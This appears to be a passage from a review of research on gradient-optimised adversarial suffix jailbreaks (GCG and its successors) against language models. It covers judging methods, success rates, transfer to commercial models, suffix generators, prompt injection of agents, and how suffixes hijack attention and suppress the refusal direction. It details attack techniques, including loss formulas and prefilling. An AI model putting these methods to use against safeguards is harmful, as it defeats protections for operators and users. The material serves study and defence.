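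Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 too high on average, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 too high. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Most of these jailbreaks were hand-written prompts or translations, so the size of the error may differ for GCG.

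The classifier from another benchmark, *HarmBench* (2024), was about as accurate on average. It is a Llama-2 model trained to output yes or no depending on whether the answer clearly does what the request asked. Biswas and colleagues adapted HarmBench's instructions for their own judge, so that vague or very short answers do not count as successes and a request for code requires actual code. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found the HarmBench classifier competitive, but the best judges in its comparison were StrongREJECT and one that breaks the decision into smaller questions.

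### How far the scores fall

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored GCG on AdvBench in two ways, by phrase matching and by asking GPT-4o whether each answer was harmful. The success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by phrase matching but 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgment. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. They also tested a variant of GCG that adds randomness to its choices. Its success rate on the Llama model was as high as 73.6% by phrase matching but barely changed by GPT-4o's judgment, so a weak scoring method can make a new attack look like an improvement.

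Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers. The answers came from GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct using all 520 AdvBench prompts. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and added 27 false ones, giving a count of 68. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 and added 6, giving a count of 33, so a strict judge can undercount successes. Many of its misses were answers to requests for fake news or fake reviews.

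The choice of judge could reverse a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2 at 4.4% and Llama-3 at 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. The moderation tool flagged dozens of Llama-3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

However, the choice of judge cannot explain most of the disagreement among published results. Many GCG studies test Llama-2-7B-Chat, including *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026), and its reported success rates on AdvBench range from 4% to 84%.

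| Study | Test | Judge | GCG success on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One suffix, 100 held-out prompts | Reasonable attempt to comply | 84% |
| Zou and colleagues | A suffix for each of 100 prompts | Reasonable attempt to comply | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues | A suffix for each prompt in a curated subset | Phrases, then GPT-4 Turbo, then a person | 54% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | A suffix for each of 100 prompts | GPT-4 | 40% |
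| Biswas and colleagues | A suffix for each of 50 prompts | Two models that must agree | 12% |
| Wan and colleagues | 520 prompts | One person | 4.2% |

The judges get stricter towards the bottom of the table, but the attack itself must also have worked far less well in Wan and colleagues' run than in 2023. None of the eight judges, phrase matching included, gave a success rate above 7.7% for either model on the answers from that run. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list five published rates for the same model, from 88% to 23.7%, and attribute the spread largely to GCG's randomness. Differences in search settings probably matter as well. A GCG success rate therefore depends as much on the particular run of the attack as on the model.

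### Stronger searches on newer models

Improved searches have raised success rates again, even under careful judging. Xu and colleagues tested TAO-Attack, their version of GCG that penalizes refusals, using the three-stage judge in the table. It succeeded on every prompt against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Each search ran for up to 500 steps, with 256 candidates per step, and started from a suffix that already worked on an easier request.

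I-GCG, the competing method, also scored 100% in that test, so the researchers ran a harder one in which each search started from a fixed, meaningless string and had up to 1,000 steps. On Llama-2, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of prompts and I-GCG on 68%. On the newer Qwen2.5-7B, both reached 100%, and TAO-Attack needed an average of 21 steps. Each search targeted a single prompt, with no held-out set, so these results do not show that any suffix was universal.

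Searches through mixtures of tokens have also become competitive since PEZ and GBDA failed. Biswas and colleagues compared four methods on 200 prompts from four benchmarks, counting a success only when both of their judges agreed. On Llama-2, their exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on 20.5% of prompts, GCG on 13.5% and projected gradient descent on 8.5%. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 60%, 49.5% and 46%. The fourth method, which optimises embeddings freely and then picks the nearest tokens, came last on both models. They also report "universal" suffixes with success rates of 12.5% on Llama-2 and 52% on Mistral. But they scored each suffix on the same 50 prompts they used to optimise it, so these rates don't measure how well it works on new prompts.

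The string's position in the prompt also affects how often the attack works. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised a separate string for each of 100 AdvBench prompts on five 7B models, once at the end of the prompt and once at the beginning. On Qwen2.5-7B, strings at the end worked on 45% of prompts and those at the beginning on 60%. On Mistral-7B, the end was better, at 94% against 71%. The researchers then also tried each finished string in the other position and counted a success if either position worked. This raised the rate for strings optimised at the beginning on Vicuna from 83% to 99%, though part of any such gain comes from having two tries.

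Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the largest held-out test of universal strings among these studies. They optimised each string on 25 AdvBench prompts, then tested it on the next 100 and finally on all 495 prompts that the search had not used. Each search had up to 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step, and strings were at most 10 tokens long. Some searches lengthened the string one token at a time, with up to 500 steps for each length. They used a newer and larger model, Gemma-3-27B, to judge whether each answer complied.

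Ordinary universal GCG did poorly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, with success rates close to those of the plain prompts. The best string for Llama worked on 71 of the 100 prompts, and the best string for Gemma from the same method worked on 31. These strings sit at the start of the model's reply, where an ordinary chatbot user cannot write but anyone running the model can. Success rates on the 495 prompts were within a few percentage points of those on the 100, which suggests that a sample of 100 is large enough to represent AdvBench. This does not show how well the strings would work on other kinds of requests.

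The same study shows that a low success rate can depend heavily on the target used in the search. On Qwen3-8B, one universal search for a suffix in the user's message worked on 1 of 100 prompts. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had also run that search by mistake with a target that dropped the word "Sure" and began with a full stop, and that version worked on 57.

### Programs that generate suffixes

GCG's search produces one suffix at a time, but the successful suffixes can be used to train a language model that writes more. Zeyi Liao and Huan Sun introduced such a model, AmpleGCG, in 2024. It reads a request and writes candidate suffixes for it. Xu and colleagues measured its success rate at 66% on Vicuna-7B and 28% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

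Rajput and Subramanyam built SALSA, a much smaller network that does not take the request as input. They trained it on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three models, three quarters of them on the small Gemma-2-2B. For each of 100 unseen AdvBench prompts, they drew 100 suffixes and counted a success if a safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, flagged at least one of the answers. SALSA succeeded on 96% of prompts on Llama-2-13B and on 100% on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. AmpleGCG-Plus, an improved version of AmpleGCG, reached 99% on Llama-2-13B and 100% on the other two. None of the three target models was used to train SALSA, so its results are a form of transfer.

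These percentages are not comparable with the 84% of 2023, which came from a single suffix tried once per prompt. With one suffix per prompt, SALSA's success rate on Llama-2-13B was 5%. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance, 15 tries would succeed at least once 54% of the time, 50 tries 92% and 100 tries 99%. The measured rates were 48%, 84% and 96%. Most of SALSA's success therefore comes from the number of tries. Many tries are practical because SALSA generates suffixes for a prompt in 0.04 seconds, compared with about six minutes for a GCG search.

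Allowing many tries per prompt also gives the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers and its errors were independent, it would report at least one success in 100 tries for 39% of prompts whose answers were all harmless. To check the quality of the flagged answers, Rajput and Subramanyam had four researchers rate 20 from each system on a five-point scale. SALSA's averaged 4.3 for harmfulness and 4.6 for relevance, while AmpleGCG-Plus's averaged 3.8 and 3.6. At least in that small sample, most of SALSA's flagged answers were real successes, and some of AmpleGCG-Plus's had little to do with the request.

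### Model size and reasoning

Tan and colleagues report that larger models resisted suffixes better. As judged by GPT-4o, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench prompts on the 0.5B model, 39.9% on the 1B model and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that good suffixes are harder to find for larger models because the loss has a more complicated shape. If this trend holds, the problem might shrink as models grow.

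The three models come from three different developers, so differences in training may explain the trend. The search was also small, with 20,000 candidates tested (200 steps of 100 each), about a thirteenth of the number in the original GCG experiments.

Comparisons within one model family show the effect of size more clearly. *HarmBench* compared models from 7 to 70 billion weights in six families, using four attack methods, and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, but large differences between families. Eddoubi and colleagues also found a large difference between families at a fixed size. GCG suffixes succeeded on 11% of prompts on DeepSeek's 7B chat model and on 94% on Mistral's. Xu and colleagues' results on size are mixed. TAO-Attack's success rate fell from 92% on Llama-2-7B to 67% on Llama-2-13B, but was 100% on both sizes of Vicuna.

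*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how quickly GCG's success rises as the attacker uses more computing power, testing Pythia models of different sizes. On four tasks, including film reviews and spam, success generally rose more slowly on the larger models. On two others, including checking whether passwords match, size made almost no difference. So larger models may take more computing power to attack on some tasks, but how developers train a model seems to matter more than its size. SALSA's 100% success on Olmo-3.1-32B, with 100 tries per prompt, also shows that having 32 billion weights does not by itself protect a model.

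Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which may help them detect harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B is one of them, and GCG's low success rate against it, 4.0%, fits that idea. The rate rose to 12.3% on a separate set of harmful coding requests. Tan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent is harder for the model to detect in code.

Xu and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off and on. Switching reasoning on raised the average number of steps from 30 to 79 for TAO-Attack and from 49 to 92 for I-GCG, but success rates still reached 90%.

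### A lower bound

A success rate measured with full access is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, provided that the judge does not overcount successes, because a better search may find working suffixes that an earlier one missed. On Llama-2, a different objective and a better choice of swaps raised the success rate from about half to 100%. On Qwen2.5-7B, moving the string to the front of the prompt added 15 percentage points, and on Qwen3-8B, changing the target raised the rate from 1% to 57%. The 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B came from one small search, so a developer could not cite it as evidence that the model is safe.

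An attacker who has a model's weights often doesn't need a suffix. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis wrote a compliant opening into the model's reply and let the model continue. They tried three openings per prompt, and at least one worked on 90% of prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. The experiment took about 7 hours on one data-centre chip, compared with about 119 hours for their most compute-intensive search. Suffixes therefore add little to the danger when the attacker controls the copy of the model. They matter more when the attacker can find them on that copy and use them on a system that someone else runs.

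If a hospital runs an unmodified open model, an attacker can download the same weights, so the white-box results apply directly to that part of the hospital's system. If the hospital has retrained the model or uses a closed one, the attacker must rely on attacks developed on another model transferring to it.

Deployed systems may also have defenses that these experiments leave out, such as filters on inputs and outputs or limits on repeated attempts. For example, if each SALSA suffix has a 5% chance of working on Llama-2-13B, blocking users after five tries would reduce the success rate per request from 96% to roughly 23%. An attacker with several accounts could raise that rate again, but tests on the model alone cannot measure by how much.

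## Experiments on models the attacker cannot inspect

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested suffixes optimised on open models against five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the attacks often succeeded. In later tests on a wider range of models, suffixes transferred well to some and hardly at all to others.

### The 2023 test

Zou and colleagues tested four suffixes on 388 AdvBench behaviours not used in the searches. Two suffixes came from separate runs on the pair of Vicuna models, one came from the run that added the two Guanaco models, and the fourth was those three joined end to end.

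| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best single short suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 14.4% | 38.4% | 1.3% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its text also gives 53.6% for GPT-4, which does not match the table.

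The last row counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked on it. That rate is right for an attacker who can try one suffix after another, but it overstates the risk from text planted in an email or document, where the attacker may get only one attempt. With one attempt, the highest rate on GPT-4 was 34.5%, and the attacker would have had to know in advance which suffix to use.

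PaLM-2's 66.0% success rate involved even more tries. Its answers varied at random under the settings Zou and colleagues used, so they drew eight answers per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any answer complied. With four suffixes, each request could get up to 32 answers.

On GPT-4, the suffixes tended to fail on the same requests, which limited the benefit of trying several. Three of the four worked individually on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If their failures had been unrelated, at least one of those three would have worked on about 65% of requests, but at least one of the four worked on only 46.9%. The joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 than a short one because the model often failed to understand the long string and asked for clarification.

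When requests with an adversarial suffix still failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded them, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them answered.

Zou and colleagues found that a longer search could make a suffix transfer less well to closed models. In their run on four models, transfer improved during the first half, while the target loss was falling steeply. In the second half the loss levelled off and transfer got worse, which they took as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the source models. They had chosen the suffix with the lowest loss in each run, so an earlier one might have transferred better.

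### Vicuna's resemblance to ChatGPT

GPT-3.5 was the easiest of the five targets. Zou and colleagues suggested this was because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it partly imitates GPT-3.5. Researchers had already found that attacks on image models transfer well between a model and its imitators. If imitation explains the result, suffixes optimized on an open model that imitated Claude should work better on Claude.

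Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LoFT*, tested a version of this idea. They started with 25 harmful requests and had the target model write up to 100 variations of each, for example by filling in blanked-out words. They collected the target's answers to these variations, discarded refusals and trained a Vicuna-based model on the rest. Then they ran GCG on the retrained model and sent the resulting suffixes to the target.

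By human evaluation, the success rate rose by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, to as much as 43.6%. It rose by 7 points on GPT-4 and by 0.5 points on Claude. Imitation therefore seems to matter a good deal for attacks on ChatGPT, but it barely helped against Claude. The retraining covered only a narrow range of requests, so a fuller imitation of Claude might have worked better.

The experiment also shows that the measured success rate on closed models depends heavily on the judge. On GPT-4, the share of answers without a refusal rose by 52.8 points, to 89.7%, but the share of harmful answers rose by only 7 points. Most of the additional answers were apparently harmless or irrelevant.

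### Thirteen open models

Closed models are hard to study because their developers can change them without notice. Zou and colleagues shared their results with the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a rerun that did not reproduce the GPT-4 figures and only partly reproduced those for PaLM-2. It gives patches by OpenAI and Google as the most plausible explanation. The suffixes still worked occasionally on both models.

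Meade, Patel and Reddy instead concentrated on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the 2025 journal version of *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimised three suffixes on each of three sets of source models from the 2023 work. They used the classifier Llama-Guard to identify harmful answers, and measured how far a suffix raised the share of these above the share for the plain request. On a sample of 256 answers, Llama-Guard's labels agreed fairly well with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

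For six of the 13 models (two sizes of Llama-2, two sizes of Gemma and two versions of Starling), the average gain was close to zero regardless of the source models. These six were the only models in the study whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety. Suffixes transferred to some of the others, including Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted them.

This test favoured the attacker by scoring each suffix on the same 25 requests used to optimise it. However, its longer searches may have reduced transfer. They averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in 2023, and Zou and colleagues had seen transfer decline in long searches. As a check, Meade and colleagues did a rerun with 500 steps and 388 unseen requests. The results roughly matched those from 2023 on Vicuna, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, and again showed no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also reproduced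 the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. The choice of target models therefore explains most of their disagreement with the 2023 paper.

Suffixes did not always transfer within a model family either. Those optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. One reason is that many of these suffixes barely worked on the model they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of three suffixes optimised on both models together produced no harmful answers from either.

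### Refusals without robustness

Models that learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone were much easier to attack. After 100 steps of GCG, suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on most of the fine-tuned models that Meade and colleagues examined closely, but did not raise it at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling.

One of the fragile models was trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. It refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the original but lacked the original's resistance to adversarial suffixes. If someone fine-tunes an open model for a clinic or a bank and adds some examples of refusals, a test with ordinary harmful requests could make the model look safe even though a short search for a suffix would defeat it.

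It is less clear whether preference optimisation makes the other models robust. Meade and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same data in two ways, once with fine-tuning and once with a common form of preference optimisation. GCG broke both versions equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for preference optimisation to work properly. Several of the robust models had also undergone extensive manual attacks during development, so the effects of the training method, the data and the amount of safety work are hard to separate.

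### A universal suffix from one request

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that a search on a single request and a single model can produce a universal suffix. They ran GCG separately on 50 harmful requests, then tried each resulting suffix on all 50.

On Llama-2, the suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were made for, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Fewer than one in ten suffixes were strongly universal.

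This result would be impossible if the search always found the best suffix for its own request, since no other suffix could do better on that request. Huang and colleagues conclude that GCG usually stops far from the best solution. When they restarted it with ten random seeds, the suffixes varied greatly in quality. Some requests also produced better suffixes than others, even after they accounted for this randomness. An attacker can therefore get a universal suffix by running many searches that each take little compute and keeping the best result.

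Universal suffixes still did not transfer to every model. The best suffix from Llama-3 worked on 94% of requests on Vicuna and 84% on a version of Mistral. But when Huang and colleagues tried 200 suffixes from four other models on Llama-2, the best worked on 2 of 50 requests. On Llama-3, the best suffix from another model worked on 1 of 50.

### Suppressing refusals

To improve transfer, Huang and colleagues added a second term to the target loss:

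loss = −(1 − β) log p(target | request + suffix) + β Σ (r · h)²

Here r is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and h is the activations at the last input token across the model's layers. The second term is large when h points strongly along r, so the search favours suffixes that keep this alignment weak. The weight β balances the two terms, and 0.75 worked best.

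The attack also uses a different target text. The model may rarely write a stock opening such as "Sure, here is", so the attack instead removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, lets the model answer the request and uses that answer as the target. The combined method is called IRIS.

On Llama-3, IRIS raised suffixes' success rate from 2% to 58% on the requests they were optimized on. The researchers then tested suffixes from Llama-3 on commercial models, using 50 new requests. Compared with plain GCG, IRIS raised the success rate from 20% to 86% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2% to 22% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 30% on GPT-4. The GPT-4o result is 11 successes in 50, so from sampling error alone, the true rate for that suffix could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

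The paper's headline results are higher, at 76% on GPT-4o and 66% on the reasoning model o3-mini. They come from combining IRIS with AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from a hand-written jailbreak and repeatedly mutates it. AutoDAN alone reached 56% on GPT-4o, so the evidence for gradient-made suffixes on that model is the 22% result.

### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from confusing universality across requests with transfer across models. All three groups found universal suffixes. Meade and colleagues' suffixes for fine-tuned models even worked on requests about hate speech and controversial topics, which the search had not covered. Their negative result was about transfer between models, and Huang and colleagues' figures for Llama-2 and Llama-3 are consistent with it.

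The papers also summarise results across suffixes differently. Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of four suffixes worked, Meade and colleagues averaged over three, and Huang and colleagues often reported the best of 50. This choice can greatly change the reported success rate, even with the same target and judge. When Huang and colleagues tried suffixes from one version of Mistral on GPT-3.5-Turbo, each on its own request, 24% worked, but the best of those suffixes worked on 92% of all the requests.

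An average describes a typical suffix, but an attacker will want the best one. Finding it by trying 50 suffixes on 50 requests means sending 2,500 messages to the target, which gives its operator a chance to notice. Choosing the best suffix after seeing the results also inflates its measured success rate. The best Llama-3 suffix chosen this way worked on 50% of requests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 20% in the test on new requests.

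Differences between judges explain less. Phrase matching probably inflated some of the 2023 figures, and Llama-Guard can count toxic text unrelated to the request as a successful attack. Its successor, which Huang and colleagues used, tended to miss fake news articles. But Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from Vicuna failed on Llama-2 with either phrase matching or Llama-Guard as the judge, and Huang and colleagues found the same with Llama-Guard's successor.

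### Newer commercial models

Few published studies test gradient-based suffixes on recent commercial models. Several papers from 2026 still rely on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which researchers have been breaking since 2023. Xu and colleagues used TAO-Attack to optimise one suffix on Vicuna-7B. It had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, and the test prompts included the 25 used in the search. SALSA, a suffix generator built by Rajput and Subramanyam, succeeded on nearly every request on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report that it remained effective on GPT-4o and credit the variety of its training suffixes. The older AmpleGCG-Plus was also tested on GPT-4o, where its success depended heavily on which models had supplied its suffixes.

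Two studies from 2026 include newer targets. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* compares many attacks on HarmBench requests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, tests prompt injection against software agents, which can take actions such as sending email.

| Study | Commercial model | Success of transferred GCG strings |
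|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GPT-4.1 | 31.3% (plain request: 16.3%) |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GPT-5 | 0% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% single-task, 7.7% universal |
| Hofer and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% |

The zero for GPT-5 reflects both the model and a content filter, because the researchers reached GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which adds its own filter. When they used their own attack, which writes fluent prompts without GCG's gradient search, GPT-5 often began a harmful answer before the filter stopped it. That attack still succeeded on 18.7% of requests. A suffix could therefore succeed more often against GPT-5 behind a weaker filter, but this test does not show how much more often.

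Hofer and colleagues' low rates are more striking because their test favoured the attacker. They optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried to transfer only strings from runs that had worked there. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, so the result did not depend on a judge's reading of an answer. However, hijacking an agent may be harder than getting a forbidden answer from a chatbot, since the agent has to call the right tool with the right details. The low rates therefore do not prove that jailbreak suffixes would also fail on these models.

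Transferring GCG strings to GPT-5 also worked less well than attacking it directly. Hofer and colleagues tried Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a gradient-free method in which a language model writes injections and revises them based on the target's responses. It succeeded in 4.7% of attempts on GPT-5, compared with less than 1% for transferred GCG strings in the main test. Over four separate attempts, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

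Strings found on Qwen3-4B transferred to three larger Qwen models, with success rates between 22% and 36%. On Qwen3-4B itself, the rates were 61% for single-task strings and 48% for universal ones. The largest of the three models has 235 billion weights, nearly 60 times as many as Qwen3-4B. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an attack on a large open model by searching on a smaller model from the same family.

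Retraining a model may make it less vulnerable to suffixes found on the original. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix searches, tested transfer between open models and versions adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Suffixes transferred much less between the two versions than might be expected given their shared architecture. This does not show that routine retraining on medical notes or loan files would protect a model, and Meade and colleagues' results show that a fine-tuned model can still be easy to attack directly. An operator would have to test the retrained model both with suffixes found on the original and with suffixes from a new search.

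## Studies of what a suffix does inside the model

Success rates don't show how a suffix works, or why one suffix works on many requests while most work on few. With access to a model's weights, researchers can record its internal activations as it processes a suffix, but this shows only that an activation pattern accompanies success. To test whether the pattern causes success, they can change those activations partway through the calculation and see whether the answer changes.

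### Attention and the residual stream

A language model processes text in a stack of layers and keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each layer updates the activation by adding to it:

new activation = old activation + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token's activation separately. Because layers add to the stream, a change made in an early layer carries forward unless a later layer cancels it.

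To compute an attention update, the model gives the current token and each earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to one. It then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If most of the weight falls on the suffix, most of the information usually comes from the suffix. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different weights.

These chat models attend only to the current and earlier tokens. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations of the request's tokens. It can affect only the template tokens that end the user's message and open the reply, and then the reply itself. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation at the last template token, so the suffix can affect that word only through that activation.

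These template tokens also seem to carry much of the model's information about safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open a reply into the middle of harmful answers. Activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations at the answer's own tokens.

### Cutting the path from the suffix to the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B to test whether a suffix acts through the last template tokens. When they stopped those tokens from attending to the suffix, the attacks failed. When they copied the activations at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

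Both experiments are causal. Blocking attention would be weak evidence on its own, since almost any damage to the model's computation might make an attack fail. But copying activations makes a failed attack work, which is hard to explain as damage.

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score. The attention update at a template token is a sum of contributions from different parts of the prompt:

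u = u_suffix + u_request + u_other

The score uses the dot product u_suffix · u to measure how much the suffix contributes in the direction of the whole update. If the whole update is (10, 0) and the suffix's part is (8, 1), the suffix supplies 8 of the 10 units in that direction and everything else supplies 2. Attention weights alone could be misleading, because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute very little.

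Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 between dominance and universality at layer 20 of the model's 26. The relationship is clear but leaves much of the variation unexplained, and correlation alone does not establish that dominance makes a suffix universal.

Two interventions provide better evidence. The first changed the GCG loss to reward this kind of attention, without requiring extra computation. The average suffix still failed on most requests, but its success rate rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1.

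The second intervention damped the same attention while the model was running. It cut the attack success rate from about 60% to between 9% and 24%, and lowered scores on tests of the model's ordinary abilities by at most about 2 percentage points. This supports the causal account, but is weaker evidence that damping would protect a deployed system, because an attacker who knew about the damping could include it in the search for a suffix.

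*AttnGCG* (2024) had already added the model's attention scores to the suffix search objective, which improved both direct attacks and transfer to other models. The suffixes still transferred poorly to the newest commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o. *Attention Slipping* (2025) describes the same shift in terms of the request, which receives less attention as the jailbreak takes effect. It proposes a defence that refocuses the model's attention on the unsafe part of the prompt.

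### The refusal direction

A second line of research asks what the suffix changes in the activations. It centres on the refusal direction r, the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless requests, which the IRIS attack also uses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it at a chosen layer and token, usually near the end of the prompt, and then erased it from the residual stream:

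x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x is an activation and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. If r̂ is (1, 0), erasing that direction changes an activation of (6, 1) to (0, 1), leaving the second component unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as listing the benefits of yoga. They tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. These results show that the direction has a causal effect on refusal. They also found that adversarial suffixes stop the direction from spreading through the model, which suggests a reason why suffixes work.

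Describing refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to each other than to refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model cannot do. Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones.

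A model may also store the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and one for refusal at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marked the request as harmful. *Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that control refusal.

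### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why some suffixes work on requests they were not optimised for. They tested four models with 1 billion to 13 billion weights. On each model, they tried all 10,000 suffixes optimised on it, pairing each suffix with the 99 requests it was not optimised for, which made 990,000 attacks per model. A larger Llama model labelled the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of them agreed with 98.65% of the labels.

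For each attack, let a be the activation for the request alone and a_s the activation once the suffix is attached. They measured

- refusal connectivity: a · r
- suffix push: a · r − a_s · r
- orthogonal shift: the length of the part of a_s − a at right angles to r

Suppose r is (1, 0), the request alone gives (6, 1), and the suffix changes this to (2, 4). The refusal connectivity is then 6, the push is 4, and the orthogonal shift is 3.

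They then fitted a statistical model of how success depends on these measures. The table converts the model's coefficients into multipliers of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Each multiplier applies when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two are average.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
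| Refusal connectivity | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

Push has the largest effect on an attack's success on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own connectivity to refusal matters more. For an otherwise typical attack, one extra standard deviation of push raises the chance of success from about 3% to 39% on Qwen, but only from 0.14% to 0.41% on Llama 3.2.

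The role of the orthogonal shift is less clear. When it is analyzed alone, a larger shift is associated with more success on all four models. When the analysis also includes push, a larger shift is associated with less success on Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably change the activations in other ways too, so the two effects cannot be cleanly separated in this data.

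How similar two requests are in meaning only weakly predicts whether a suffix that works on one will transfer to the other. One extra standard deviation of similarity multiplies the odds of transfer by 1.9 on Qwen, the largest effect, and by only 1.06 on Vicuna. Similarity accounts for less than 5% of the variation in transfer on every model. An operator who finds a suffix that works on one kind of request therefore should not assume that it threatens only that kind.

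All of these results are correlational. Ball and colleagues also measured push with the suffix attached, on the same requests whose outcomes push was meant to predict. A model about to comply would probably show a weaker refusal signal whatever the cause, so some of the correlation may be a result of the attack's success rather than a cause of it.

The paper's interventions had small effects. Adding a reward for push to the GCG loss on Llama 3.2 raised successes from 552 to 855 in 40,000 attacks (1.4% to 2.1%) at the best of six settings, but some other settings lowered the rate to about 1%. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000 attacks, also at the best of six settings. Rewording requests to be less aligned with refusal made them easier to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

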